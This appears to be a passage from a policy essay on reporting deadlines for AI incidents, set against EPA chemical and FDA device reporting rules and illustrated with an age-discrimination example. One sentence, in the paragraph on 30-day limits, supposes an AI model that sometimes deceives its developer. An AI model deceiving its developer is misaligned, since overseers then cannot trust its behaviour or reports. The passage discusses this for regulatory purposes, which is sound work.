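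| A test shows a serious risk, but nobody has suffered harm | 30 days | Next quarterly summary |
| A near miss or minor fault | Quarterly summary | Only if the regulator asks |

A 72-hour deadline suits an incident that is over but may recur elsewhere. A laboratory that has lost control of its model weights can do little to recover them, but hospitals and other likely targets can prepare. California's 15-day deadline is too long for a first warning but about right for a preliminary explanation, since engineers can usually reconstruct one event in two weeks. Some will need longer to find the root cause, and a regulator should let them report that they are still looking.

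Ninety days is too long for a first warning about discrimination. Suppose each of the seller's 200 customers wrongly rejects five older applicants a month. If the seller warns them on day 90 instead of day 15, about 2,500 more applicants are wrongly rejected. The first notice needs to state only the size of the gap and the affected software versions. The seller can use the remaining 75 days to work out whether the gap is unlawful, repair the model and identify the people already harmed.

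The 30-day limit for risks will work only if the law defines which test results count. Toxicologists have agreed methods for deciding whether an increase in tumours is significant, so EPA could tell companies to report such an increase without further debate. For bias, a legislature could require a report when the selection ratio is below 0.80 in a test with enough applicants to rule out chance. There is no comparable standard for an AI model that sometimes deceives its developer. Until there is one, developers will have to report a pattern of behaviour and explain why it worries them, and different laboratories will set different thresholds.

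Enforcement may also be harder for AI than in the older industries. People usually know when a car has crashed or a pump has stopped, and they can complain if the manufacturer says nothing, but an applicant rejected because software gave them a low score sees only the rejection. Of the 5.1 million device reports from 2015 to 2019, only 215 concerned products that the FDA classed as software. This is partly because there were far fewer such products than pumps or implants, but doctors probably also blamed themselves or the patient's illness for some of the software's mistakes.

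AI models also change much faster than chemicals. The amnesty was useful because a study that found tumours in 1975 was still worth having in 1991. A 30-day report on an AI model may describe a version that the developer has already replaced, so the developer should state in the report which other versions and products share the fault.
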